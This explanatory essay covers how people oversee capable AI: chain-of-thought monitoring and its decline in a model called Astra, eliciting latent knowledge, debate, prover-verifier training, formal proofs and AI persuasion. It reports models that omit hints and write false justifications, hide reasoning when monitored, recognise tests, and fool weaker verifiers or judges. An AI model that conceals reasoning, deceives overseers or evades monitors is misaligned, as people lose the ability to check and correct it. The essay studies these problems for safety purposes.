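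Pachocki describes leaving the reasoning unsupervised as a deliberate policy. If training rewards only outcomes, the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in its chain of thought, so overseers can watch the process that makes it more capable. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users to avoid pressure to make it presentable. Pachocki acknowledges that hiding it also stopped competitors from training their own models on it, though he calls that a secondary reason.

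The policy gives up possible benefits of supervising the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that supervision could make models safer, and it could also help with tasks whose results are hard to judge. They recommend weighing these benefits against the loss of monitorability, and they warn against committing unconditionally to keeping chains of thought as they are.

### How readable reasoning could be lost

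The wording may drift even without supervision. Training on outcomes rewards any text that leads to the right answer, whether or not a person could read it. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that R1-Zero, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone, produced reasoning that mixed languages and was hard to read. Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 reasoning models. Apart from Claude, the models sometimes wrote passages that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, then gave readable answers.

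Jose found that accuracy fell by 53 per cent when he restricted models to the legible parts of their reasoning, which suggests that some of the illegible text helped them reach correct answers. But when he had models attempt the same questions repeatedly, their less legible attempts were neither more nor less accurate. Some of the illegible text may therefore be a harmless by-product of training. Korbak said in a talk on chain-of-thought monitorability that models already used words in idiosyncratic ways, but that it was unclear how much this hampered monitoring.

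Developers can also change the reasoning by training on it, sometimes without meaning to. For example, they may penalise long chains of thought to save money. Training the final answers to look good may also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during reinforcement learning, but its investigation found no clear loss of monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that this evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The result suggests that a small amount of such training does little visible damage, but it doesn't establish what amount would be harmful.

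Models may also need fewer written steps as they become more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their initial training has made them better at predicting text. The usual measure of prediction is log-perplexity, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for OpenAI's latest models. In natural logarithms, these figures correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and more than 45 per cent. If this relationship holds, avoiding one training mistake won't be enough to preserve monitorability, because the loss comes partly from the same progress that makes the models useful.

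Astra is the clearest case so far. In an independent test cited by Understanding AI, its odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable succeeded on 20 per cent of such tasks, Astra would succeed on about 68 per cent. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary, reports an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 30 minutes without writing out its reasoning. The commentary's prediction, based on Astra's general ability, had been 5 to 9 minutes. AISI cautioned that the estimate may be too high because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

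Finally, engineers can build models that do more of their reasoning in internal *vectors*, which are long lists of numbers. Korbak and colleagues cite experimental designs of this kind by Hao and colleagues and by Geiping and colleagues. A vector can hold far more information than a word or other token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 holds at most about 18 bits, while a list of 10,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold 160,000, though a model may use only a small part of that.

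Astra has a modest version of such a design, called *recurrent depth*. Information from a later layer returns to an earlier one before the model writes its next token, so the model uses some layers more than once. Pachocki has said that the depth of the computation behind each token in OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the 1,000-step example, doubling the depth from 100 to 200 would cut the minimum number of times the calculation must pass through text from nine to four. With a tenfold increase, the model could do the whole calculation without writing anything.

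Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang are safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, for reasons the two sides dispute. They argued in a joint letter that companies shouldn't adopt developments that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. Pachocki has said he shares the worry but that OpenAI hasn't gone far in this direction.

### Readable reasoning that leaves things out

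A chain of thought can be readable and still be a poor account of what the model did, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its arithmetic. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores *legibility* (whether a reader can follow the text) separately from *coverage* (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer).

Only a loss of legibility could be direct evidence that a model uses concepts people lack, and that evidence would be weak. A passage that switches between English and Chinese, or uses a private shorthand, may be unreadable to many people but contain only ordinary ideas. When coverage is low, the text gives no evidence either way, because the missing reasoning could use any concepts. Researchers would have to look for that reasoning inside the model, as they do with the J-space.

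In April 2025, Anthropic gave models test questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often produced false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hint.

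In July 2026 Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected that leaving out a hint is different from inventing a justification. A hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them, just as a student who has glimpsed the answer may still reach it by a valid route. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. So 25 per cent is a poor estimate of how often Claude's reasoning was faithful overall, but it does show that an overseer couldn't count on the text to mention something that had changed the answer.

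A misleading account of a model's reasoning can leave a reviewer worse off than no account. In a simulated security test by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of what the earlier GPT-6 Astra had done. It missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, but the same model did both reviews, so shared blind spots alone don't explain the increase. The written justifications may have persuaded the reviewer. OpenAI's report doesn't explain the increase or give the number of records. Exame notes that other studies found cases where reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone did not.

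Written reasoning can also reveal things that nobody asked about. In a November study, OpenAI measured how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, they did so in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real coding sessions OpenAI analysed. A good track record would be less valuable if models could tell when people were checking, and here the evidence that they sometimes can comes from their own readable reasoning.

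### Measuring monitorability

Faithfulness is hard to measure directly, and an overseer may not need it. A monitor can catch a model that is stealing data even if the chain of thought omits half of the model's reasons. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues therefore test whether a monitor can work out specific facts about a model's behaviour. In some tests, they make a controlled change to the model's input and check whether the monitor notices its effect on the reasoning. In others, the problem has known routes to a solution, and the monitor must identify which one the model took. In a third group, the monitor must predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated.

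They multiply the share of bad cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{behaviour present}) \times P(\text{no flag} \mid \text{behaviour absent})$$

A monitor that flags everything catches every bad case but scores 0, because it never clears an innocent one. A monitor that flags at random half the time scores 0.25. One that catches 90 per cent of bad cases and clears 95 per cent of innocent ones scores about 0.86. The score's reliability depends on the test cases, however, and a model trying to avoid detection might behave differently from the models in the tests.

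Researchers also measure *controllability*, a model's ability to change its written reasoning on request. For example, they might ask a model to solve a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome" in its chain of thought. A model that can't do this when asked probably can't disguise its reasoning unprompted either. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that current models were bad at it. Most scored below 10 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. One model told to avoid "XOR", a term from logic, used the word four more times after noting that it had already written it. Reinforcement learning reduced controllability more than tenfold, which suggested that further training would make monitoring easier.

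### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

Six months later the trend had reversed. In OpenAI's safety report on Astra, the model controlled 60.9 per cent of its chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

The report also describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. Even when monitors saw both, Astra was significantly less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths, partly because it writes less and so gives a monitor less to examine. When the model knew that a monitor was present, it sometimes revealed less of its reasoning. It became harder to catch when told to be less monitorable, but the opposite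 instruction didn't help.

Other findings are more reassuring. Monitors that saw only actions reportedly worked better on Astra than on earlier models. OpenAI also gave Astra mathematical side tasks that required written reasoning and asked it to conceal them, and a monitor with access to everything always detected them. OpenAI concludes that the risk is probably limited to misbehaviour that doesn't need a chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* replies that a harmful plan might need written steps, none of which has to look harmful. This seems right. A mathematical side task is a poor test of that possibility, because the monitor is looking for the calculation steps themselves.

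OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many of the more serious warnings as Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. But the number of warnings could halve without any change in behaviour if the monitor detected fewer of the violations. If its detection rate fell from 90 to 45 per cent, 100 violations would produce 45 warnings instead of 90. Some of the improvement is probably real, because action monitoring has been successful, but the number of warnings can't show how much.

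The cause of the decline is disputed. Korbak, who was still at OpenAI in September, attributed it to a jump in intelligence and ruled out architecture and direct training on the reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* questions this explanation because the decline was larger than earlier trends suggested and was concentrated in tests where openness would count against the model. OpenAI's November study identifies a wider set of causes. Some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can both increase controllability. The finding about reinforcement learning conflicts with the March result, so the effect of reinforcement learning probably depends on how developers do it.

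A model's control over its reasoning and its ability to reason without written steps are also only indirect measures of monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the November tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding detection. The study still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

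### Whether the decline can be reversed

Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise much of this, so they can no longer keep training entirely away from the reasoning. Second, models have become better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning. Third, they can do much more without writing anything.

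None of these reasons involves a language that people can't read. Models could still drift into one, but the decline that OpenAI has measured mostly concerns what a model leaves out of its written reasoning and how much it controls what it does write. The decline is therefore a serious problem for oversight, but it provides almost no evidence that models have come to think in concepts people lack.

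Pachocki hopes that OpenAI can make its models more monitorable again by better understanding how different training objectives interact. He also wants to combine the chain of thought with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal activity. Another option is to use a smaller model that reasons at greater length. OpenAI has found that such a model can sometimes match a larger one that writes out little reasoning, and it is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power to run.

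Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. The quantity they want to increase is *mutual information*:

$$I(C; Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

The mutual information is the uncertainty about the output $Y$ given only the question $X$, minus the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought $C$. If four outputs are equally likely beforehand and the reasoning shows which one the model will give, the mutual information is 2 bits. The training uses no monitor, so it doesn't directly reward a model for fooling a monitor. Bakker and Anwar tested the training on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, including compression and training against a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three.

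The result is encouraging because it suggests that developers can restore monitorability after losing it, although nobody has shown that the method works on a model as capable as Astra. Mutual information also doesn't measure readability. It would stay the same if every chain of thought were rewritten in a private code, as long as each coded text corresponded to exactly one original. Developers who used this method would still need to check that people could read the chains of thought.

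If a model's written reasoning became unreadable, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate it. Someone would have to check the translations without being able to read the original. One way would be to test whether the translations predict what the model does next better than its earlier actions alone do. A translator could pass that test on ordinary tasks and still fail on rare, dangerous ones, so the test would need to include cases where researchers already knew what the model was trying to do.

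## Whether people can judge answers they could not reach

An overseer who can't read a model's reasoning may still be able to check its answer, because checking is often much easier than solving. It takes some work to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is a solution. Nobody can find the factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number, yet a laptop could check proposed factors in an instant. *Scalable oversight*, a set of methods for weaker judges to supervise more capable systems, relies on finding similar shortcuts for judging an AI's work.

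Such shortcuts don't always exist. Two factors are enough to show that 8,051 isn't prime, but no comparable piece of evidence shows that a large program is free of security holes, because finding nothing wrong in one part reveals little about the rest. It is usually hard to show that a plan is safe for the same reason. People could judge a plan by its results instead, but a capable machine might produce results that only look good.

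### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, illustrate this danger with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's many locks and traps. Its predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Most action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, but people can watch the predicted video and say whether the diamond is still there. The AI searches for actions that lead to videos people approve of.

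A video may show a safe diamond because the diamond is safe, or because someone has swapped it for a fake or tampered with the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts the video when there has been tampering, something in its calculations must reflect the tampering. To extract that information, Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, an extra piece of network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

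People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A *direct translator* finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and restates it in human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and reports that. If $D(x)$ and $H(x)$ are their answers in case $x$, and $S$ is the set of cases that people can label correctly, then

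$$D(x) = H(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } S$$

Both reporters therefore have the same training error, so the labels provide no basis for choosing the translator. The reporters disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person, which is when the overseer most needs the truth. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the simulator fits the labels better than the translator does, because it reproduces their mistakes.

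Translation gets harder the more the predictor's ontology differs from the person's. A person might sort the diamond's possible locations into "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator only has to find the diamond in that record and see which of the three categories fits. A predictor that works with atoms or fields would need a much longer translation. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which the predictor's variables aren't higher-level or lower-level versions of ours, or anything a person would recognise as an abstraction. In 2021 they thought language models might already do some of their thinking this way. Gurnee and colleagues later found that deliberate reasoning in Claude depends heavily on patterns that correspond to words, which is some evidence against this,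 at least for that part of the model's activity.

One proposed remedy is to favour the simpler reporter. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people draw conclusions, whereas the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. Training could therefore minimise

$$L(r) + \lambda K(r)$$

where $L(r)$ is the reporter's error, $K(r)$ is its complexity and $\lambda$ sets how much complexity counts. Since the errors are equal, the less complex reporter wins.

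The counterexample is a predictor whose ontology is very far from ours. The simulator's complexity depends only on people, so it stays the same however strange the predictor becomes, but the translator's complexity grows. For illustration, suppose the simulator takes 20 million lines of code. The translator takes 100,000 lines if the predictor works with solid objects, and ten times more for each step down to molecules, atoms and fields. The translator is still shorter than the simulator for atoms, at 10 million lines, but not for fields, at 100 million. The remedy works when the ontologies are close, so its prospects depend largely on whether Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right.

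Christiano and colleagues also consider using AI assistants to teach people more science, so that they could recognise more kinds of tampering. They object that training a network may be a far more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process whose steps people understand. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might take much less compute to train than one that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. People might be able to learn any single concept from a machine, as the grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's, and still fall further behind what machines know.

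Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want a method that keeps working however capable the models become. Their counterexamples therefore don't show that a real reporter would deceive anyone. Ordinary training might well produce the translator, but people couldn't tell whether it had from the reporter's answers to questions they can check.

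### Debate between machines

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AIs argue about a question or a proposed action. The AIs take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Because one AI can win only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate between two AIs might work for a large change to a program. The first AI writes the code, and the second objects that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second replies that one step relies on a library that doesn't behave as claimed. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library is in use,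 which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

Debate can greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. Suppose an argument has a million steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds only one step is left for the judge to check, since $2^{20}$ is just over a million. In theory, a judge with modest abilities can settle questions this way even when nobody could write out the full argument.

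Debate is a promising way to judge reasoning that is too long to read. It can also help with reasoning that uses unfamiliar concepts, but only if the debaters can break those concepts down into steps the judge understands. Breaking them down usually makes the argument longer, so this only works if debate can handle the extra length.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The theoretical result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the mistake in a wrong argument. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that when people debated physics questions in front of human judges, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

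Prime numbers provide a simplified example, because a person can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If an odd number $n$ is prime, $2^{n-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $n$. Dividing $2^{14}$, which is 16,384, by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 3 and 5. More reliable tests of this kind work on numbers with hundreds of digits.

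Suppose an honest debater has used such a test to show that a huge number isn't prime. The dishonest debater replies that the number has no prime factor below some value $X$ and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If she could reliably pick a false claim, round after round, she could factor the number, which nobody knows how to do.

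Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on a search for factors. The physics arguments were harder to deal with because honest ones looked much the same. The honest arguments were also long, and an error in any of many steps could undermine them. In one of them, the two sides' confidence in any basic claim differed at most between roughly 100 per cent and 96 per cent, which is too small a difference for any human judge to assess reliably.

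Checking steps at random works only for robust arguments. If one bad step in 1,000 is enough to ruin an argument, a judge who checks ten steps has a 1 per cent chance of finding it. But if the argument fails only when at least a fifth of its steps are wrong, ten random checks of a failed argument will find an error with a probability of at least

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions don't rest on arguments this robust. Experts can be justified in being 90 per cent sure of far more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step. Their concepts let them reason briefly, and they often trust those concepts from long experience rather than from having derived them from simpler principles. When an expert translates a conclusion into the layperson's terms, the argument may become so long that the expert can no longer spot the mistakes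 in it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argues that even when an AI's own version of a calculation is short, the version a person could check may have too many steps for the AI to write out.

### Debating the probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem, under certain conditions, by no longer asking the opponent to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover then picks a smaller claim and says whether its estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. If the prover got the direction right, it scores points in proportion to the estimator's error. In the earlier rounds, where no person has judged the claims, the score depends on whether the estimate for a claim is consistent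 with the estimates for its parts.

Suppose a dishonest prover splits a false claim into ten parts, nine true and one false, and neither it nor the estimator can tell which is false. The estimator can say that each part is 90 per cent likely to be true but that they certainly aren't all true. The prover then has to pick a part, and will usually pick a true one, where the estimator's probability is off by only 0.1. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error is at most about 0.01, so the prover gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't find either.

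The drawback is that an estimator could use the same tactic against a true claim, by casting a little doubt on every part. The theorem therefore requires the honest prover's argument to be *stable*. If every part has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for some reasonably small number $\rho$. For example, suppose that six of nine studies find that a drug works. To destroy the majority, two of the six would have to be wrong. If someone overturned two of them at random, each would have a one in three chance of being wrong and the majority would certainly disappear, so $\rho$ is 3. In an argument with nine parts that must all be true, overturning one at random is enough. Each part then has only a one in nine chance of being wrong, so $\rho$ is 9.

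The difference grows quickly with the number of rounds, $d$, because training needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates to get a useful signal. With five rounds, that is 243 debates when $\rho$ is 3 and 59,049 when $\rho$ is 9.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the theorem's main statement in July 2026 after finding an error. The corrected theorem guarantees that an honest prover can win if it can answer every smaller claim correctly and has a stable way of breaking up the question. The guarantee against dishonest provers requires neither condition, so when an argument is unstable, the method fails by rejecting a true claim, which is usually safer than accepting a false one. But that guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so an overseer can't use it to conclude that the winner of a particular debate is right.

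The theorem also assumes that people judge the final claims correctly, so it doesn't protect against systematic mistakes in their judgements. In addition, the limit on the estimator's computing contains a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 512 for three parts and about 134 million for nine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have shown that the obfuscated arguments problem isn't inevitable, but it is not yet known whether real models can be trained this way with a practical amount of computing.

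### Training solutions to be easy to check

Another approach is to train a model to write answers that a weaker judge can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this with primary-school mathematics problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

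They then trained two models from the GPT-4 family against each other. They rewarded the larger model, the prover, for solutions that convinced the smaller one, the verifier. These solutions had to be correct when the prover played a helpful role and incorrect when it played a sneaky one. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on examples that included the prover's latest attempts to fool it.

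Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became easier for people to judge. By the end, people judged them about as well as the original model's solutions, and the helpful prover was substantially more accurate than that model. It was still less accurate than the model trained only to be correct, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. They suggest that developers might reduce this gap by letting one model reason without having to be legible and training another to turn the result into a readable justification. That would also avoid putting pressure on the chain of thought itself.

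Training against a small model helped people even though no people took part in the training, which is encouraging. However, the people in this experiment could have solved the problems themselves with more time, so it tested whether they could judge answers quickly, not whether they could judge answers beyond their ability. The method also needs problems with known answers. In a small and partly flawed pilot study, the sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch as training went on.

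The gap in ability between the prover and the verifier mattered too. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's, but became unstable when it had used a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues say poor settings might explain the failure, but they also suspect a verifier can be too weak for the method to work. If so, training models to write solutions that people can check may stop working once the models are far enough ahead of people.

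### What a proof checker leaves to people

Formal proof largely avoids this problem. Lean is far simpler than the models that write proofs for it, but it could check Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It only has to apply fixed rules, so a mistake is no more likely to pass because it is persuasive.

However, Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement someone has written. A person still has to decide whether that statement is the intended one. Consider a program that is supposed to sort a list of numbers into ascending order. A programmer might write the requirement for its output $b_1, \ldots, b_n$ as

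$$b_1 \le b_2 \le \cdots \le b_n$$

A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, probably because it seemed too obvious to mention.

Familiar symbols can also have unexpected meanings. When Lean subtracts one natural number from another, the result never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Someone who wrote $a - b + b = a$ would expect it to be true for all natural numbers, but in Lean it is false when $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 5.

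People could deal with this difficulty for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement is short and mathematicians already agree on its meaning. A claim such as "this system is safe" has neither advantage. If an AI wrote the control software for a chemical plant, a formal proof could show that the software never commands a pressure above 8 bar, whatever the sensor readings. This would be valuable, since testing couldn't cover every possible sequence of readings. But the proof wouldn't show that the tank can withstand 8 bar, that the valves respond correctly to the software or that the sensors work.

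The vault has the same weakness. People can fairly easily state precisely that the camera will show a diamond, but it is much harder to state that the diamond will be there in a way that rules out every trick. Some important safety claims can't yet be stated formally. For instance, nobody can write a formal statement that an AI never manipulates people, because philosophers still lack a good account of what distinguishes manipulation from persuasion. An AI could propose a definition, but people would have to judge whether it matched what they meant, including in cases they hadn't thought of.

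Formal proof can still reduce how much people have to judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument, since these tend to fail if any step is wrong, and using debate for parts that depend on a lot of uncertain evidence. In the chemical plant, a proof would cover the software, and a debate would cover the strength of the tank. People would still have to judge, among other things, whether the formal statements meant what they should.

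### When the machine is persuasive

People who have to judge an answer may also have to listen to a machine argue for it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points on average, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

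The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After this, the debaters' average effect was 9.7 points, still about four points below the AI's. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

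The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than the coached debaters.

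The most troubling result for anyone who hopes to rely on human judges is that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false also had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A person who can't follow a technical argument is probably even less able to notice false claims.

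But the experiments didn't test oversight. Participants gave opinions on policy rather than answering questions with known answers, and nobody argued the other side. Ordinary survey participants might also be easier to persuade than trained reviewers. The AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months among those the researchers contacted again. This fading would matter less for an overseer, who might approve a plan minutes after the conversation.

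In a debate, both sides would have equally fast and fluent AIs, so neither would have an advantage in speed. But if false claims are as persuasive as true ones, the honest side gains nothing from being right unless the judge can check something. This is a good reason to prefer debates that end in one small, checkable claim over debates in which the judge weighs two long speeches. Limiting the length and speed of arguments would probably also help, although an AI under such limits was still about as persuasive as the average coached debater.

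Replacing the human judge with another AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the AI Security Institute's test, GPT-6.2 Astra missed far more violations when it could read the earlier model's reasoning as well as its actions.

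## What happens to plans that assume human understanding

Developers write safety plans for systems that don't exist yet, so they have to guess how people will supervise those systems. Such a plan can become obsolete in three ways. Someone may solve the problem another way, making the plan unnecessary. The means of supervision may stop working while the danger remains. Or AI may advance faster than the plan assumed, so that powerful systems arrive before the methods for supervising them.

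### When another method solves the problem

Other methods have often made AI researchers' plans unnecessary. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) looks back over 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that exploit computing power have been the most effective "by a large margin". Researchers kept trying to build human knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped in the short term, but progress levelled off, and the breakthroughs came from search and learning on a much larger scale.

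Sutton's explanation is that most researchers work as if the available computing power will stay the same. If its cost halves every two years, a fixed budget buys nearly three times as much after three years and about a thousand times as much after twenty, but experts can't supply knowledge a thousand times faster. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* cites his example of computer chess, where brute-force search on specialised hardware beat programs that relied on knowledge of the game.

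Chess programmers only needed their machines to win, so they lost nothing they needed by ignoring human ideas. But a machine that performs better by methods nobody understands still needs supervision, and may be harder to supervise. Sutton gives a good reason to expect developers to abandon human-like methods, but no reason to think they can do without human understanding. To do without it, they would need another way to know that a machine is safe, as Lean provides another way to know that a proof is correct.

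In weather forecasting, a learned method has overtaken one that people understand. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long calculated its forecasts from the physics of the atmosphere. In February 2025 it began to run a neural network, the AIFS, alongside its physics-based system. ECMWF (2025) reported that the network outperformed the physics-based system on many measures, by up to 20 per cent, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

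The network still depends on the older system. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that forecasting networks mostly learn from ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather and from the physics-based system's estimates of current conditions. They also need such an estimate to start each forecast. Forecasters produce it by *data assimilation*, which corrects a recent short forecast with new observations. For a single temperature, a simple version is

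$$x_{\text{new}} = x_f + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_o^2}\,(x_o - x_f)$$

where $x_f$ is the forecast, $x_o$ is the observation, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_o$ are their typical errors. If the forecast is 14 degrees with an error of 1, and a thermometer reads 16 with an error of 0.5, the estimate is 15.6. The real calculation handles millions of values together and uses physics to work out what a reading in one place implies about the weather elsewhere.

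ECMWF therefore revised its plan rather than replacing it. A 2026 release upgraded both systems, adding the network's first forecasts of waves and snow cover, and ECMWF is exploring hybrids. The physics might still become unnecessary later if networks learn to work directly from raw observations. Even then, forecasters would have a strong check on the network, because they can compare each forecast with the actual weather within days. Few questions about an AI system's safety can be tested against results every day.

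### OpenAI's reliance on readable reasoning

OpenAI's plan to read its models' chains of thought assumes that a model can't do serious harm without writing something that reveals it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* divides this assumption into two testable claims. One is that the model lacks dangerous capabilities when it can't write out its reasoning. The other is that monitors can detect any dangerous capability that written reasoning makes possible. Both claims are harder to support for GPT-6 Astra, because it can do more without writing out its reasoning and has more control over what it writes.

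Monitoring is a clear case of a means of supervision losing its power, though it hasn't failed completely. OpenAI has changed how it describes monitoring's role. In April 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) called monitorability an important part of the company's safety strategy. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* described the model's own alignment as the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

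These statements are compatible with Pachocki's description of chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's primary bet, because he was writing about how the company checks whether its alignment training has worked. But the two layers aren't independent. If alignment is the main protection and reading the chain of thought is the main way to check it, then a decline in monitorability also makes it harder for anyone to know how well that protection works.

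OpenAI responded partly by monitoring more. It now runs its misalignment monitors whenever outside users have Astra use tools, which takes a significant amount of computing. This should catch problems that a smaller programme would miss. However, coverage can't rise above 100 per cent, so OpenAI won't be able to make up for a further decline by widening it.

Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to be a growing bottleneck for AI progress, and says OpenAI will withhold further scaling if necessary. He doesn't say what level of monitorability would lead it to do so. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, said other companies might go further even if OpenAI stops at Astra's modest change of design. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry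 standard, which he said would need careful technical specifications as well as political will.

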